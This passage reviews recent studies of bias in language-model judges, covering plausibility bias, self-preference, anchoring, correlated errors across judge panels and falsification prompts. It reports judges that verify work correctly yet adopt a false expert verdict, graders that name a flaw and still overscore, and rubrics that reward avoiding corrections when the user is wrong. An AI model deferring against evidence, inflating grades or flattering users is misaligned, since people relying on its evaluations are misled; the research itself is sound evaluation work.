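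*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of plausibility on language models' judgements of validity. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it was 35 points more accurate when the conclusion's plausibility favoured the right answer than when it favoured the wrong one. Reasoning step by step reduced this gap to 10 points, and for Qwen3-14B it reduced the gap from 21 points to 1. A model that always gave the same answer would have a gap of zero. The paper also reports that these models represent "plausible" and "valid" in similar ways internally. Adding the pattern for plausibility to a model's internal activity could change its verdict on validity, and separating the two patterns reduced the bias.

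Models can also be slow to revise a belief. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models respond to evidence against their earlier conclusions and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended thinking suppressed this bias in Qwen3-32B. For syllogisms, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a more direct remedy that combines a language model with formal verification. This works for checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but most rationales also depend on disputed facts.

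Recognising a flaw does not always stop a judge from giving too high a mark. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), model graders were too generous to students' solutions that reached the right answer or took a plausible route. In two of the paper's examples, the grader named the student's key error and still scored the solution too high. This seems similar to the lower standard that people apply to arguments for conclusions they believe. A plausible explanation can have a similar effect. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer the same, and found that ordinary explanations shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

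#### Judging their own answers

A model would usually reach the same conclusion again, so having it judge its own answer is a natural test of prior agreement. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model it tested on medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken this preference. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced it, so hiding the names is unlikely to solve the problem.

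But some apparent self-preference is just poor judgement. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the alternative, and replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. Judges often favoured the substitute nearly as much as their own answer. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39% chance of being better, only 7 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes. Most of the apparent self-preference therefore came from uncertainty on hard questions. However, the judge may share a mistake with the other model, and this comparison would not count that as self-preference.

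Models also stick to a first answer when they can see it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), showing models their own answer made them more confident in it without any new information, and less willing to change it when advice contradicted it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about earlier scores left in a judge's instructions. Developers can delete an earlier answer or score before asking a model to judge again, but they can't delete it from a person's memory.

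#### Verdicts from someone else

Giving an AI judge tools to check the facts doesn't fully stop it from being swayed by a suggested verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to see whether another AI had completed a task. The researchers added a note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. When the note was false, it overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In about seven in ten of these cases with the two Claude models, the judge checked the work and reached the right conclusion, but then adopted the expert's supposed verdict. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but it is closer to deference, since the judge's own conclusion was right.

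A one-line instruction telling the judge to rely on the evidence and not defer to earlier verdicts reduced these harmful reversals from 18% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reduced helpful reversals, in which a correct note fixed a mistake, from 30% to 12%. For a judge that is right 80% of the time and always gets a note contradicting it, the instruction would raise final accuracy from 72% to 78%, which is still below the 80% the judge would reach without notes. If the judge were usually wrong and the notes usually right, the instruction would lower accuracy.

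#### Panels and prompts

A panel of models has the same weakness as a panel of people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Because AI judges' errors are correlated, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and no number of judges with the same correlation could provide more than 4.8. The errors of the most accurate models were even more strongly correlated, including between models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. A developer could do the same with human raters by including some well-known misconceptions in the comparisons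 they rate.

Considering the opposite can help models too. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (*Failing to Falsify*, 2026) gave models a version of Wason's number puzzle and tried two prompts based on research with people. One told the model to test numbers that were opposite in some way to its previous test. The other asked it to find two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for the rest, so that every test gave information about one of them. The table averages their results.

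| | Ordinary prompt | Test opposites | Find two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models that reasoned before answering | 42% found the rule | 55% | 57% |
| Five that answered directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The prompts clearly helped only the models that reasoned first. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained a small model on its own attempts to test opposites. After training, it solved 60% of a set of competition mathematics problems when it could retry wrong answers, up from 33%. These tasks measure whether a model looks for evidence against its own guess, so they don't show that the prompts would make it a fairer judge of someone else's argument.

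Even a model with no opinion about a claim can reward agreement if its instructions do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested judges that favoured values such as supportiveness, using grading rubrics that an AI wrote from a prompt with no mention of sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony still rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Rewriting the rubrics to stress the opposite values helped only a little, lowering inappropriate agreement by about 1 percentage point compared with a neutral rubric. Stressing the original values raised it by about 2 points, so the gap between the two versions was 2.95 points.
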